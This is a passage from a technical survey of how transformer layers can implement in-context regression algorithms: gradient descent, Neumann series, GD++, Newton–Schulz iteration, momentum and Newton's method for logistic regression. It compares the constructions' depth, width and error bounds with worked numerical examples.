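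Akyürek and colleagues give no bound on the total error from these approximate divisions and multiplications. Small penalties are difficult because the starting matrix I/λ then has very large entries. When λ = 0, I/λ is undefined, so the method can only approach ordinary least squares as λ goes to 0.

### Gradient descent on the ridge objective

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer that runs gradient descent on the ridge objective, one step per layer. This construction avoids division and has an explicit error bound. Each token holds an input, a label, a copy of the current weights w and a few constants, so the width grows only in proportion to the input dimension d.

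This construction uses ReLU attention instead of linear or softmax attention. It replaces every score s with max(s, 0) and divides by the number of tokens. Example j has the score (wᵀxⱼ − yⱼ)/2 in one head and the negative of that score in another, so ReLU sets one of the two to zero. The heads have values of opposite sign, so whichever score is positive, the layer adds −(η/n)(wᵀxⱼ − yⱼ)xⱼ to the weights, which is exactly the example's contribution to a gradient step. A third head subtracts the penalty's contribution. An extra entry in the keys pushes the query token's score far below zero, so ReLU masks that token by setting its score to zero. After the last step, a final layer multiplies the weights by the query input.

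Their Theorem 4 holds for all prompts on which the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n lie between α and β, the inputs have length at most B_x, and the ridge weights have length at most B_w/2. With at most three heads per layer and

L = ⌈2κ_λ log(B_xB_w/2ε)⌉ + 1 layers, where κ_λ = (β + λ/n)/(α + λ/n),

the prediction is within ε of the ridge prediction. (Bai and colleagues average the squared error over the examples, so the λ in their formulas is λ/n here.) The penalty makes the problem easier. On the two-point prompt, λ = 1 lowers the condition number from 4 to 2.5, and with fewer examples than dimensions κ_λ stays finite even though XᵀX has no inverse.

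For B_x = B_w = 2 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 28 layers on the two-point prompt, but 8 gradient steps and the final layer are enough for the query (1, 1). The formula overestimates partly because the proof uses a general bound for smooth convex functions. For squared error, each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most 1 − 1/κ_λ, so about half as many layers would be enough.

With exact arithmetic, the only error here comes from stopping early, because two ReLU heads compute the gradient of the squared error exactly. Other losses, such as the logistic loss, need more heads and leave a small error in each layer. Bai and colleagues prove that these errors add up only linearly with depth, because a short enough gradient step on a convex function never moves two starting points further apart. Early errors therefore don't grow as later layers add their own. Without convexity,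 the errors can grow exponentially. In ridge regression, each step also shrinks the errors from earlier layers. If every layer makes an error of at most δ in the weights, the total error stays below κ_λδ at any depth. For the two-point prompt, this bound is 2.5δ.

Two corollaries of the approximation result bound the prediction error. For least squares with at least roughly d examples, a network with on the order of κ log(κn/σ) layers has an expected squared error at most about dσ²/n above that of the best linear predictor, where σ² is the noise variance. This is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors. For Gaussian inputs, weights and noise, ridge regression is Bayes-optimal, and on the order of log(1/ε) layers bring the expected error within ε of the optimum. The constant in this second layer count depends on the noise. When n = d and d is large, the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n run from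 nearly 0 to about 4. With weights of variance 1/d, as in the corollary, the matching penalty λ/n is σ². If σ = 0.1, κ_λ is about 400 and the layer count from Theorem 4 is in the thousands.

Bai and colleagues also bound how many training prompts it takes to find such a network. Their bound on the excess error has the earlier dσ²/n term and a term that shrinks like κd/√m, where m is the number of training prompts. The bound assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss within a given size limit, which nobody can guarantee for gradient-based training.

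### Choosing the penalty from the examples

The right penalty depends on the noise level, which may differ from prompt to prompt. One can choose it by holding back some of the examples, fitting the rest with several penalties, and keeping the fit that predicts the held-back examples best. Bai and colleagues construct a transformer that does a soft version of this in one forward pass. An entry in each token marks it as a fitting or a validation example. Separate heads run K ridge regressions in parallel on the fitting examples. Three further layers compute the K validation errors and output a weighted average of the fits whose error is within a small tolerance of the lowest.

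They apply this to prompts whose noise has one of K levels. The Bayes-optimal prediction is a weighted average of K ridge predictions, with weights that depend on the examples in a complicated way. The validation network doesn't compute this average, but its expected error exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ((log K)/n)^(1/3), which shrinks slowly as the number of examples n grows. With two noise levels and 40 examples, the expression is still 0.26, so the guarantee is useful only for long prompts.

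In experiments from 2023, Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on prompts with two noise levels, σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. After 20 examples it came close to the optimal error at both levels, which no ridge regression with a single fixed penalty did. Transformers trained on only one level were near-optimal at that level and worse at the other. The transformer trained on both must therefore have adapted to the noise in the prompt. The errors would look the same whether it did this by validation, by estimating the noise directly or in some other way.

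A simpler way to select an algorithm is to check the labels before fitting anything. A single attention layer with six heads can measure how many of the labels are 0 or 1, and the rest of the network can then use logistic regression if all of them are and least squares otherwise.

### Transforming the query instead of the weights

The ridge prediction is x_queryᵀA⁻¹Xᵀy, so a network can apply A⁻¹ to either x_query or Xᵀy. If it has computed z = A⁻¹x_query, a single linear attention layer can then compute the prediction as Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢᵀz), which has the same form as the sum in a gradient step from zero weights. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, prove that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate z, and that the error falls as layers are added.

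The approximation is a truncated Neumann series, the matrix version of 1/(1 − b) = 1 + b + b² + …:

A⁻¹ = η(I + B + B² + …), where B = I − ηA.

It converges if η is positive and less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of A. Adding one term at a time gives the recursion

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η(XᵀXzₖ + λzₖ − x_query), z₀ = 0.

Linear attention computes the product XᵀXzₖ = Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢᵀzₖ) by using the inputs as both keys and values and zₖ as the query. Tokens have to hold x, z and the label, so the width is again proportional to d. If η is the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, each layer multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/κ_λ. This is linear convergence, in which the number of correct digits grows in proportion to depth.

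The rate and the predictions are the same as for gradient descent. K gradient steps on the ridge objective, starting from zero, give the weights η(I + B + … + Bᴷ⁻¹)Xᵀy, which have the same matrix in front as z_K. The table shows both computations on the two-point prompt with λ = 1 and η = 0.2, for the query (1, 1).

| Steps | Weights in gradient descent | Transformed query | Prediction of both |
|---|---|---|---|
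| 1 | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.2, 0.2) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.32, 0.8) | (0.32, 0.2) | 1.12 |
| 3 | (0.392, 0.8) | (0.392, 0.2) | 1.192 |
| Limit | (0.5, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2) | 1.3 |

These two networks produce the same outputs, but we can tell them apart by their activations. One uses gradient descent to compute weights that depend on the labels but not on the query. The other transforms the query without using the labels, so changing the labels would affect only its last layer.

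Von Oswald and colleagues transform the query because their networks use a causal mask. They train the networks to predict every next observation in a sequence, so each observation is the label of the one before. If the layers updated labels, as in the one-layer gradient descent construction, each token's residual would come only from the examples before that token. A later token would then add up residuals from many different weight vectors, which would not be gradient descent on any one set of examples. Transformed queries avoid this because each token updates its own z using inputs that never change.

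Both methods leave much of the network's capacity unused. Their predictions are polynomials in the prompt's entries, and the degree of these polynomials rises by two per layer, while the highest degree that linear attention can reach triples with each layer. Newton–Schulz iteration converges much faster by using this tripling growth.

Von Oswald and colleagues also propose changing the architecture so that the depth is not needed. Their mesa-layer is an attention layer that solves a ridge regression exactly, with the keys as inputs and the values as labels, and applies the solution to the query. (Mesa-optimization is their term for an optimization procedure that a network acquires in training.) The layer updates the inverse A⁻¹ with the Sherman–Morrison formula at every token, which adds only two matrix–vector and two vector–vector products to the computation in a standard layer. But each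 update depends on the previous one, so training cannot process all positions in parallel. Ordinary linear attention is a limiting case. When the penalty λ is very large, A⁻¹ is close to I/λ, so the ridge solution is close to a single gradient step of size 1/λ.

### A closed form for one variable

With one input variable and an intercept, no matrix inverse is necessary. The least-squares prediction at a point u is

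ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the means of the inputs and labels, V is the variance of the inputs and C their covariance with the labels. The formula has only one division. (Ridge regression with a penalty on the slope would divide by V + λ/n instead.) Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, published in July, computes it in two layers of linear attention, with two heads, four entries per token and no feed-forward layers. The network applies layer normalization to the output of the attention heads before the residual connection adds it to the token.

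The first layer computes the two means and subtracts them from every token. In the second, one head computes C(u − x̄) at the query and the other computes V. Take the examples (0, 1) and (4, 9) and the query 3. The means are 2 and 5, V is 4, and C is 8. The attention output at the query is then

(4, 8δ, −8δ, −4)

for a tiny constant δ. The standard deviation of these entries is almost exactly 4/√2, so normalization turns 8δ into 2√2·δ. Apart from the known factor √2·δ, this is the slope, 2, times u − x̄, which is 1 here. The residual connection adds the contribution of ȳ, and the output weights undo the scaling and flip the sign, which gives 5 + 2 = 7.

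In the July version, the attention sums include the query token, so the means are slightly wrong and the construction requires a long prompt. A sequel from November, Hagiwara's *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026), masks the query out of the sums and works for prompts of any length. The remaining error comes from δ and vanishes as δ shrinks. But small values of δ require extreme weights. The attention matrices contain entries of size R²n, where R is a constant that has to be large. With n = 50 and R = 50, these entries reach 125,000.

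| Construction | Attention | Layers | Width | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman–Morrison updates (Akyürek and colleagues) | Softmax, causal | Proportional to n | Proportional to d² | No explicit bound |
| Gradient descent on the ridge objective (Bai and colleagues) | ReLU, divided by the number of tokens | 2κ_λ log(B_xB_w/2ε) + 1 | Proportional to d | At most ε |
| Neumann series (von Oswald and colleagues) | Linear, causal | About κ_λ log(1/ε) | Proportional to d | Shrinks by a constant factor per layer |
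| Closed form, one variable, no penalty (Hagiwara, November) | Linear, query masked, with layer normalization | 2 | 4 | Vanishes as R grows |

### Whether small trained networks use the closed form

Both of Hagiwara's papers also train networks of this size, ten for each version. The prompts contain 50 examples with standard normal inputs, random slopes and intercepts, and noise of variance 0.04. The training target is the least-squares prediction rather than the noisy label. An ℓ₁ penalty, which pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, makes the trained weights easier to read.

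In the construction, the second layer's normalization divides by a number proportional to V. If a trained network follows the construction, 1/V should therefore have a correlation of almost 1 with the reciprocal of the standard deviation that the network divides by at the query. Hagiwara measured this correlation in the trained network over 1,000 new prompts. In each paper, it exceeded 0.9 in two of the ten runs.

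The other runs were often just as accurate. In the July experiments, the run with the lowest error had a correlation of 0.51, and another with nearly the same error had 0.10. In November, the most accurate run had a correlation of 0.97, but the next best had 0.46. Normalization is the only operation in these networks that is not a polynomial, so the runs with low correlations must either use it differently or approximate the division by a polynomial. Hagiwara acknowledges in the July paper that other kinds of solver may exist.

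Hagiwara fitted the output of the best November run to ten candidate terms, including the three in the formula, ȳ, (C/V)u and (C/V)x̄. The coefficients of these three were 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, and all others were below 0.02 in size. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because any network that learned the target would show the same coefficients. The source of each term within the network is more informative. One entry of the query token supplies the whole slope term, (C/V)u, as in the construction. But the other 50 tokens, which the construction ignores, supply 95% of the ȳ term and three quarters of the x̄ term. Several terms that are not in the formula, such as ȳ/V, come from both the query token and the other tokens with opposite signs, and cancel.

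Hagiwara attributes these departures to the fact that linear attention can produce the same output with different weights, and concludes that the network uses the construction apart from such differences in weights. This is possible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, since almost any departure could count as another way of writing the same computation. The evidence also comes from one run out of ten. Hagiwara notes that the ℓ₁ penalty is unnatural and may bias the predictions, and that the network may compute a closed form only because it is too small to perform enough gradient steps.

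Gradient descent remains a candidate. In an appendix, Hagiwara runs it on the slope alone, with the means already known. One step leaves a mean squared error of 0.043, but four steps with the best step size leave 0.000061, against 0.000058 for the trained network. Hagiwara doubts that two layers could carry out four steps, since the July paper's construction uses three layers for two steps. But that construction shows only that three layers are enough for two steps. After four steps, the prediction is a polynomial of degree 9 in the entries of the prompt. Two linear attention layers can also reach degree 9, but no higher, so the degree alone doesn't rule out four steps in two layers.

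Four steps do so well because these prompts hardly require dividing by V. With 50 standard normal inputs, V is usually within about 20% of 1, and a polynomial approximates 1/V closely over such a narrow range. Testing on prompts with more widely spread inputs would distinguish the two explanations, because gradient descent with a step size suited to V = 1 diverges once V exceeds 2, while the closed form is correct for any V. Neither paper reports this test.

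## Newton's method and other second-order constructions

Gradient descent and the Neumann series need a number of layers proportional to the condition number κ, because every layer works with the same inputs. If the layers transform the inputs, each one can make the problem better conditioned for the next, and the number of layers grows only with log κ. GD++ does this with almost no change to the gradient descent construction. Newton–Schulz iteration reaches a similar rate by storing an approximate inverse in the tokens.

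### GD++

Von Oswald and colleagues introduced GD++ to describe what their trained multi-layer networks compute. One head of linear attention performs a step, with the matrices

W_K = W_Q = [I 0; 0 0], W_V = [I 0; w₀ᵀ −1], P = [−γI 0; 0 ηI].

The only additions to the gradient descent construction are the identity block in W_V and the block −γI in P. With them, the layer still takes a gradient step in the label slot, and it also replaces every input x, including the query, by

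x − γ Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢᵀx) = (I − γS)x, where S = XᵀX.

This multiplies the inputs by 1 − γs in a direction where S has eigenvalue s, so for small γ it shrinks them most along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. On the two-point prompt, S is diag(1, 4). With γ = 1/8, the input (1, 0) becomes (0.875, 0) and (0, 2) becomes (0, 1). The singular values of X change from 1 and 2 to 0.875 and 1, and κ falls from 4 to about 1.31.

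The next layer can therefore take a much longer step. Suppose the first layer uses η = 0.25, as in the earlier example, which leaves 0.75 of the first label and a prediction of 1.25 for the query (1, 1). The largest eigenvalue is now 1 instead of 4, so the second layer can use η = 1. This reduces the first label to 0.176 and raises the prediction to 1.824. The correct answer is 2, and two plain gradient steps of size 0.25 reach only 1.4375.

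Transforming the inputs doesn't change the correct answer, because the query goes through the same transformation. If G is the product of all the transformations so far, a label wᵀx equals (G⁻¹w)ᵀ(Gx), so the new problem has different regression weights but the same predictions. This fails if G has no inverse. With γ = 1/4, for example, the factor 1 − 4γ is zero, and the layer deletes the second coordinate of every input.

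The role of G is clearest if the first layers only transform the inputs and the last one takes a single gradient step from zero. The prediction is then

η (Gx_query)ᵀ(GXᵀy) = x_queryᵀ(ηG²)Xᵀy,

which equals the least-squares prediction if ηG² = S⁻¹. GD++ therefore has to make G proportional to the inverse square root of S. On the two-point prompt, γ = 1/7 achieves this in one layer, since G = diag(6/7, 3/7) and (49/36)·G² = diag(1, 1/4). But γ is part of the network's weights, so it cannot adjust to each prompt, and a general guarantee has to come from repeating the transformation.

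### Why GD++ converges at second order

Von Oswald and colleagues explained the speed of GD++ only heuristically, by the better conditioning and a resemblance to a heavily truncated Neumann series. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved a rate. Their argument follows the eigenvalues of S from layer to layer. Since both copies of X in XᵀX change, an eigenvalue s becomes

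s(1 − γs)².

This function rises until s = 1/(3γ) and then falls to zero at s = 1/γ. Vladymyrov and colleagues set γ = 1/(3s_max), which puts all eigenvalues on the rising part and preserves their order. The largest eigenvalue falls to 4/9 of its value, while very small ones hardly change. The new condition number is

κ′ = κ · (4/9) / (1 − 1/(3κ))².

When κ is large, each layer reduces it to slightly less than half its value. When κ = 1 + δ with δ small, the formula gives κ′ ≈ 1 + ¾δ², so each layer roughly squares δ. Starting from κ = 4, successive layers give 2.12, 1.32, 1.05, 1.002 and 1.0000025.

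The last layer takes one gradient step. If all eigenvalues lie between 1 and 1 + δ, a step of size 1 from zero gives the weights Xᵀy = Sw*, where w* is the least-squares solution. These differ from w* by (S − I)w*, which is at most δ times as long as w*. Noise in the labels makes no difference to this argument, because the residuals of the least-squares fit are orthogonal to the inputs and stay so under any linear transformation of them. After translating the error back to the original inputs, Vladymyrov and colleagues obtain an error of at most ε‖x_query‖‖w*‖ with a number of layers of order

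log κ + log log(1/ε).

This is the rate of Newton–Schulz iteration, and the updates are also similar. If the largest singular value of X is scaled to 1, the layer maps a singular value σ to σ(1 − σ²/3). This is 2/3 times σ(3 − σ²)/2, the update in the version of Newton–Schulz iteration that makes all singular values of a matrix equal to 1. The name GD++ is therefore somewhat misleading, since the algorithm is a second-order method.

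The weights only need to work for a range of prompts. Each layer's γ is 9/4 times the previous layer's, and the sequence depends on the largest eigenvalue the theorem allows, not on the individual prompt. Tokens keep their width of d + 1 because the transformed inputs overwrite the old ones.

Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, found a related update rule by training a linear transformer on a different task, filling in missing blocks of low-rank matrices. They extracted the rule algebraically and proved that it converges at second order when the network sees all the data at once.

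### Newton–Schulz iteration in attention layers

Newton–Schulz iteration improves an approximate inverse M of S by the update M ← 2M − MSM. Storing M takes d² numbers. Fu and colleagues instead represent M by its products with the inputs, so the token of example j holds the pair (Mxⱼ, xⱼ) and no token holds all of M.

Each iteration takes one layer. To update token t, attention uses −½xₜ as the query vector and Mxⱼ as both key and value. The sum over the examples is

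−½ Σⱼ Mxⱼ(xⱼᵀMxₜ) = −½ MSMxₜ.

The residual connection adds this to Mxₜ, and the feed-forward layer doubles the result, so the token then holds (2M − MSM)xₜ, as required. The Neumann series construction is similar, but its keys and values are the original inputs, so each layer multiplies by S only once. In the Newton construction, the keys and values improve along with M, which makes it faster.

Fu and colleagues use ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero, so they need two heads with scores of opposite sign to recover them. Their proof sketch gives both heads the same value matrix, which would produce the absolute value of each score. The second head's value matrix needs a minus sign to produce the original score.

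Their Theorem 5.1 states that k + 8 layers with a width proportional to d reproduce k iterations. The first three layers compute the starting point M₀ = αS. The last five bring in the labels, which the iterations don't use. They form the products Mxⱼyⱼ, sum them to obtain the regression weights, copy the weights to the query token and take their inner product with the query input. These steps use the mul operation of Akyürek and colleagues, which multiplies only approximately.

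Besides its ReLU, the construction differs from a standard transformer in having no causal mask. Adding one would break the construction, because each token would then build up a different matrix M. The attention weights also contain the number of examples n, although Fu and colleagues note that the network could count the examples instead.

Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, store the matrices explicitly. In their Lemma 4.1, the tokens are the columns of a stack of four d × d blocks, which contain M, the transpose of the matrix to invert, zeros, and the identity. The width is therefore 4d. Two layers of linear attention with two heads each perform one iteration for any matrix, and a single layer is enough if the matrix is symmetric, as S is. It is easy to see why one layer can do it. A linear attention head multiplies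 three blocks together, so one head can compute −MSM and the other M·I·I = M. Adding both to the existing M gives 2M − MSM. (These two products don't rely on symmetry, so the second layer seems unnecessary even for other matrices.)

For regression, the construction in their Theorem 4.2 needs T + 3 layers and a width of 4d + 3 to run T iterations. The extra layers compute S and carry out the final multiplications with the query and the labels. The construction also needs an unusual prompt, which must include three copies of the identity matrix and spread the query's entries over d tokens. An earlier construction from 2023, which treated a looped transformer as a general-purpose computer, needed thirteen layers per iteration.

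Giannou and colleagues remark that their method extends to ridge regression by inverting S + λI, which is simple when a token can hold a column of the identity. The other constructions can get the same effect with a standard trick, which is to append d examples with inputs √λ times the unit vectors and labels of zero. Least squares on the longer prompt equals ridge regression on the original, because the extra examples add λI to S and nothing to Xᵀy.

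### The starting scale and the slow first steps

The iteration converges from M₀ = αS only if α lies strictly between 0 and 2/s_max², as Giannou and colleagues require. Since α is fixed in the weights, the same value must be small enough for every prompt. Fu and colleagues' theorem holds for any examples, but it guarantees only that the network reproduces the iteration, even when the iteration diverges. For the two-point prompt, α = 1/16 is well inside the interval. If the inputs were 19% longer, α would be at the upper limit, because s_max² grows with the fourth power of their length.

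Choosing α cautiously slows convergence. With M₀ = S/16, the product M₀S is diag(1/16, 1), so the second direction is correct from the start but the first has a relative error of 0.9375. Each iteration squares this error, so it shrinks slowly at first. Gradient descent with step size 0.25 also solves the second direction in one step and multiplies the error in the first by 0.75 per step. The table shows the error remaining in the first direction. GD++ uses all but its last layer to transform the inputs, as in the proof, and then takes one gradient step with the inverse of the largest eigenvalue as its step size.

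| Steps | Gradient descent | Newton–Schulz from S/16 | GD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.772 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.597 | 0.245 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 0.237 | 0.127 | 0.0018 |
| 6 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0.0000025 |

Newton–Schulz is behind gradient descent after four steps and clearly ahead after five. If we count the eight extra layers in Fu and colleagues' construction, it moves ahead only at the sixth iteration, when 14 gradient steps would leave an error of 0.018.

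The slow start is mainly due to the choice of M₀ = αS. It gives M₀S a condition number of κ², where a multiple of the identity would give κ, and this roughly doubles the number of early steps. Starting from I/4 would leave an error of only 0.0001 after five iterations. But αS has an advantage when there are fewer examples than dimensions. In directions where S is zero, M starts at zero and stays there, so the iteration converges to the pseudo-inverse. If M₀ is a multiple of the identity, M doubles in these directions at every step. This doesn't affect the prediction in exact arithmetic, since Xᵀy has no component in those directions, but the numbers stored in the tokens become large.

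Iterations of higher order shorten the early phase. Giannou and colleagues describe a family in which the n-th-order method raises the error to the power n:

Mₖ₊₁ = Mₖ Σₘ (−1)ᵐ C(n, m+1)(SMₖ)ᵐ, with m running from 0 to n − 1,

where C(n, m+1) is the binomial coefficient. For n = 2 this is Newton–Schulz, and for n = 3 it is M(3I − 3SM + (SM)²). On the two-point prompt, four third-order steps from S/16 leave an error of 0.005, against 0.356 for four ordinary ones. In a network, however, a third-order step isn't a bargain. It contains a product of five matrices, whereas one layer of linear attention multiplies only three, so it takes at least two layers. In two layers, Newton–Schulz raises the error to the fourth power.

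### Polynomial degree and the number of layers

The speed of all these methods depends on how quickly they build up powers of S. Each approximates the inverse of S by a polynomial in S, which must be close to 1/s for every eigenvalue s in the relevant range. Over a range from 1 to κ, achieving error ε takes a polynomial of degree on the order of √κ·log(1/ε).

With fixed inputs, k gradient steps give a prediction of degree 2k + 1 in the entries of the prompt, while k layers of GD++ reach degree 3ᵏ, the most that linear attention allows. After five layers, the two degrees are 11 and 243, and the degree for Newton–Schulz lies between them. Starting from M₀ = αS, the first Newton–Schulz iteration gives 2αS − α²S³, the second reaches S⁷, and the k-th reaches S to the power 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. Giannou and colleagues point out that two layers of linear attention could reach S⁹, which is slightly more than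 the S⁷ that Newton–Schulz uses but less than the S¹⁷ that two third-order steps would need.

With fixed inputs, plain gradient descent needs a number of layers proportional to κ because it repeats one step size, but it can need fewer if the step size varies. Two steps of sizes 1 and 1/4 solve the two-point prompt exactly, since each removes the error in one direction. Chebyshev iteration chooses the coefficients of its steps to minimize the worst error over a range of eigenvalues, and needs on the order of √κ·log(1/ε) steps.

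*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (2024) proves lower bounds for prompts whose input covariance has eigenvalues between 1 and κ. A restricted form of attention needs at least on the order of √κ heads, which Chebyshev iteration achieves. Without the restriction, the lower bound is of order log κ, which the construction by Fu and colleagues matches. Both bounds hold for linear and ReLU attention.

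For κ = 100 and a relative error of one millionth in the worst direction, the methods need the following numbers of layers:

| Method | Inputs | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, best fixed step size | Fixed | 691 |
| Chebyshev iteration | Fixed | 73 |
| Newton–Schulz from S/s_max² (Fu and colleagues) | Tokens also hold Mx | 26 |
| Newton–Schulz from S/s_max² (Giannou and colleagues) | Tokens hold columns of M and S | 21 |
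| GD++ | Transformed in every layer | 11 |

These counts assume that the weights exactly suit the range of eigenvalues. They also show why it is easier to rule out plain gradient descent from a trained network's depth than to identify a particular second-order method. Vladymyrov and colleagues suggest that GD++ may explain why standard transformers appear to behave like Newton's method.

### Momentum and conjugate gradients

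Between gradient descent and Newton's method are algorithms that combine the current gradient with earlier ones. Dutta and Sra (2024), in *Toward generalizable learning of all (linear) first-order methods via memory augmented Transformers*, implement them by giving a linear transformer a memory that passes from layer to layer. With Z for the matrix of tokens, layer ℓ computes

R_ℓ = Attn(Z_ℓ) + γ_ℓR_{ℓ−1}, Z_{ℓ+1} = Z_ℓ + (α_ℓ/n)R_ℓ.

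In the label slots, the attention output is the new gradient step, and the memory R adds a fraction of the previous update, so the result is gradient descent with momentum. A second version keeps every past update in a separate register, and each layer combines them with its own coefficients.

Dutta and Sra also state that the first version can implement the conjugate gradient method, which solves a d-dimensional least-squares problem in at most d steps. The formulas have the same form, but the conjugate gradient method computes α and γ anew for each problem, with γ equal to the ratio of the squared lengths of the last two gradients. In the network both are fixed weights, so values that reproduce the method on one prompt generally won't on another. Dutta and Sra acknowledge this and call the learned algorithm "CGD-like". With fixed coefficients it remains a polynomial method whose degree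 grows linearly with depth, so the depth it needs still grows as √κ.

A transformer that uses the same coefficients for every prompt can still do well on average. Dutta and Sra trained four-layer networks of this kind on prompts with 20 examples in 5 dimensions, and they were competitive with conjugate gradients, which adapted to each prompt. When each layer also had its own preconditioning matrix, the network often did better than conjugate gradients. This second comparison favours the network because the covariance of the inputs stayed the same throughout each training run. Training can fit the preconditioners to that covariance, which ordinary conjugate gradients is not given.

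A linear transformer can implement something like momentum without a separate memory. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, in any linear transformer that masks the query token out of the keys, the input slot of example i always has the form Gxᵢ + yᵢu, where the matrix G and the vector u depend on the prompt. GD++ keeps u at zero. If the weights let labels influence the inputs, u accumulates gradients from earlier layers and feeds them into later updates of the regression weights, as momentum does. The exact formulas use matrices where ordinary momentum uses single numbers.

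If the labels influence the updates, the network can also respond to noise, which GD++ cannot measure because its transformations depend only on the inputs. Vladymyrov and colleagues give a two-layer example with very long prompts and inputs scaled so that S ≈ I. The ridge weights are then Xᵀy/(1 + σ²), where σ² is the noise variance. The first layer computes a multiple of Xᵀy, and the second rescales it by a linear function of the average squared label, which is close to σ². If the variance is always 1 or 9, the correct factors are 0.5 and 0.1, and the function 0.55 − 0.05σ² gives both exactly. At a variance of 4, it gives 0.35 instead of the correct 0.2.

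### Logistic regression

For squared error, inverting S once solves the problem. Logistic regression is harder because the matrix to invert changes with the current estimate. The labels are ±1, and the regularized loss is

f(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢwᵀxᵢ)) + (μ/2)‖w‖².

Its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, is

H = (1/n)XᵀDX + μI,

where D is diagonal with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and pᵢ is the probability that the current w assigns to the wrong label for example i. Newton's method multiplies the gradient g by H⁻¹ before taking a step. Giannou and colleagues construct a transformer for the damped version,

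w ← w − [2√μ / (2√μ + λ)] H⁻¹g, with λ = √(gᵀH⁻¹g).

Here λ measures the distance from the minimum and is not a ridge penalty. The damping shortens the step far from the minimum, where a full Newton step could overshoot. If the computation is exact, each step lowers the rescaled loss f/4μ by at least 0.02 until λ falls below 1/4, after which convergence is quadratic.

In each step, ReLU feed-forward layers approximate the pᵢ, the entries of D and their products with the inputs, and linear attention assembles the gradient and the Hessian. Newton–Schulz iteration then inverts the Hessian, further feed-forward layers approximate the step size, and a final multiplication gives the update. One step takes 11 + 2k layers, where k is the number of Newton–Schulz iterations. Apart from terms in μ, k is at most about 2 log κ_f + log log(1/ε²), where κ_f is the largest condition number of the Hessian.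 The penalty keeps κ_f small. With inputs of length at most 1, as the theorem assumes, and μ = 0.1, κ_f is at most 3.5, and about 8 iterations, or 27 layers in total, are enough for an error of 0.01 per step.

The number of outer steps also grows like log log(1/ε) after the slow first phase. Giannou and colleagues give the depth as log log(1/ε), although multiplying the inner and outer counts gives (log log(1/ε))². Both grow extremely slowly, so the first phase can matter more in practice. With μ = 0.1 and a start at zero, the guaranteed decrease of 0.02 per step means that this phase could take up to 87 steps.

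The main difficulty is the width the construction needs, which is proportional to 1/ε⁴ if the error of each step is to stay below ε. Errors of size ε in each step can change the final weights by an amount of order √ε, so a final error of ε requires errors of ε² per step and a width of order 1/ε⁸. For ε = 0.01 this is 10¹⁶, ignoring constants. The square root in λ accounts for part of this width, since near zero an error of δ in λ² becomes an error of √δ in λ. The width is only an upper bound, and a better way of approximating these functions might reduce it greatly.

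Giannou and colleagues trained transformers of width 32 to output the solution of Newton's method for prompts with 26 examples in 5 dimensions and μ = 0.1. Counting 13 layers for each Newton step, they found that the trained networks reached a low loss in far fewer layers than the construction would need. The networks are therefore unlikely to follow the construction, but the loss alone is not enough to tell what they do instead.

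For the logistic loss, Bai and colleagues' ReLU construction needs on the order of 1/ε² heads per layer to approximate each gradient within ε. Zhang and Cao's normalized gradient descent avoids such approximations by using the exponential loss, and needs only one softmax head per layer and tokens of width 2d.

Zhang and Cao's construction also has a different target, the maximum-margin solution, which is the separating rule that keeps the nearest example as far from the boundary as possible. They assume that a linear rule separates the labels perfectly, in which case the exponential loss has no minimum and the weights grow without limit, but the direction of the weights converges to this solution. After L layers with a constant step size, the error in direction is at most of order (log n)/L, which is a first-order rate. An error of 0.01 takes on the order of 100·log n layers. The network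 is far narrower than Giannou and colleagues', but its depth grows much faster as the required error shrinks.

Zhang and Cao also show that training can find such a layer. They train a single softmax layer, starting from zero weights, to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent on Gaussian inputs with variance s² in every direction and at least on the order of d² examples. They prove that the layer instead converges to a step of normalized gradient descent, and interpret this as evidence that transformers can discover a different algorithm from the one they are trained to imitate. However, training could reach only a narrow range of algorithms in this setup. By their lemma, training from zero changes only two numbers in the weight matrices, the step size and a scaling of the inputs, and all positive values of these numbers give a normalized step.

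The two algorithms also behave almost identically on the training prompts. With many examples in high dimensions, the loss at a random starting vector of length one is almost always close to exp(s²/2), so dividing by the loss has nearly the same effect as changing the step size. Accordingly, the learned step size is close to exp(s²/2) times the teacher's. Repeating the trained layer L times gives a network whose error relative to the true rule is of order (log n)/L plus d/n, up to a logarithmic factor in the second term. This guarantee holds for all centred input distributions with a log-concave density and an invertible covariance, including uniform and Laplace distributions absent from training.

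## What training finds in linear attention networks

Trained weights are easiest to compare with a construction in linear attention, because each head affects the output only through two matrix products. For a single layer, several groups have proved what the best weights are and that training can reach them. For deeper networks, the theorems are partial and most of the evidence comes from experiments.

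### The best single layer

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, study one head of linear attention with the query left out of the keys and values. Inputs and regression weights are standard Gaussian, and the labels have noise of variance σ². Their Theorem 1 states that any weights with the lowest possible training loss make the layer output

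(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢᵀx_query),

which is one gradient descent step from zero on the average squared error. They give the step size as a ratio of two expectations, which works out to

η = n/(n + d + 1 + σ²).

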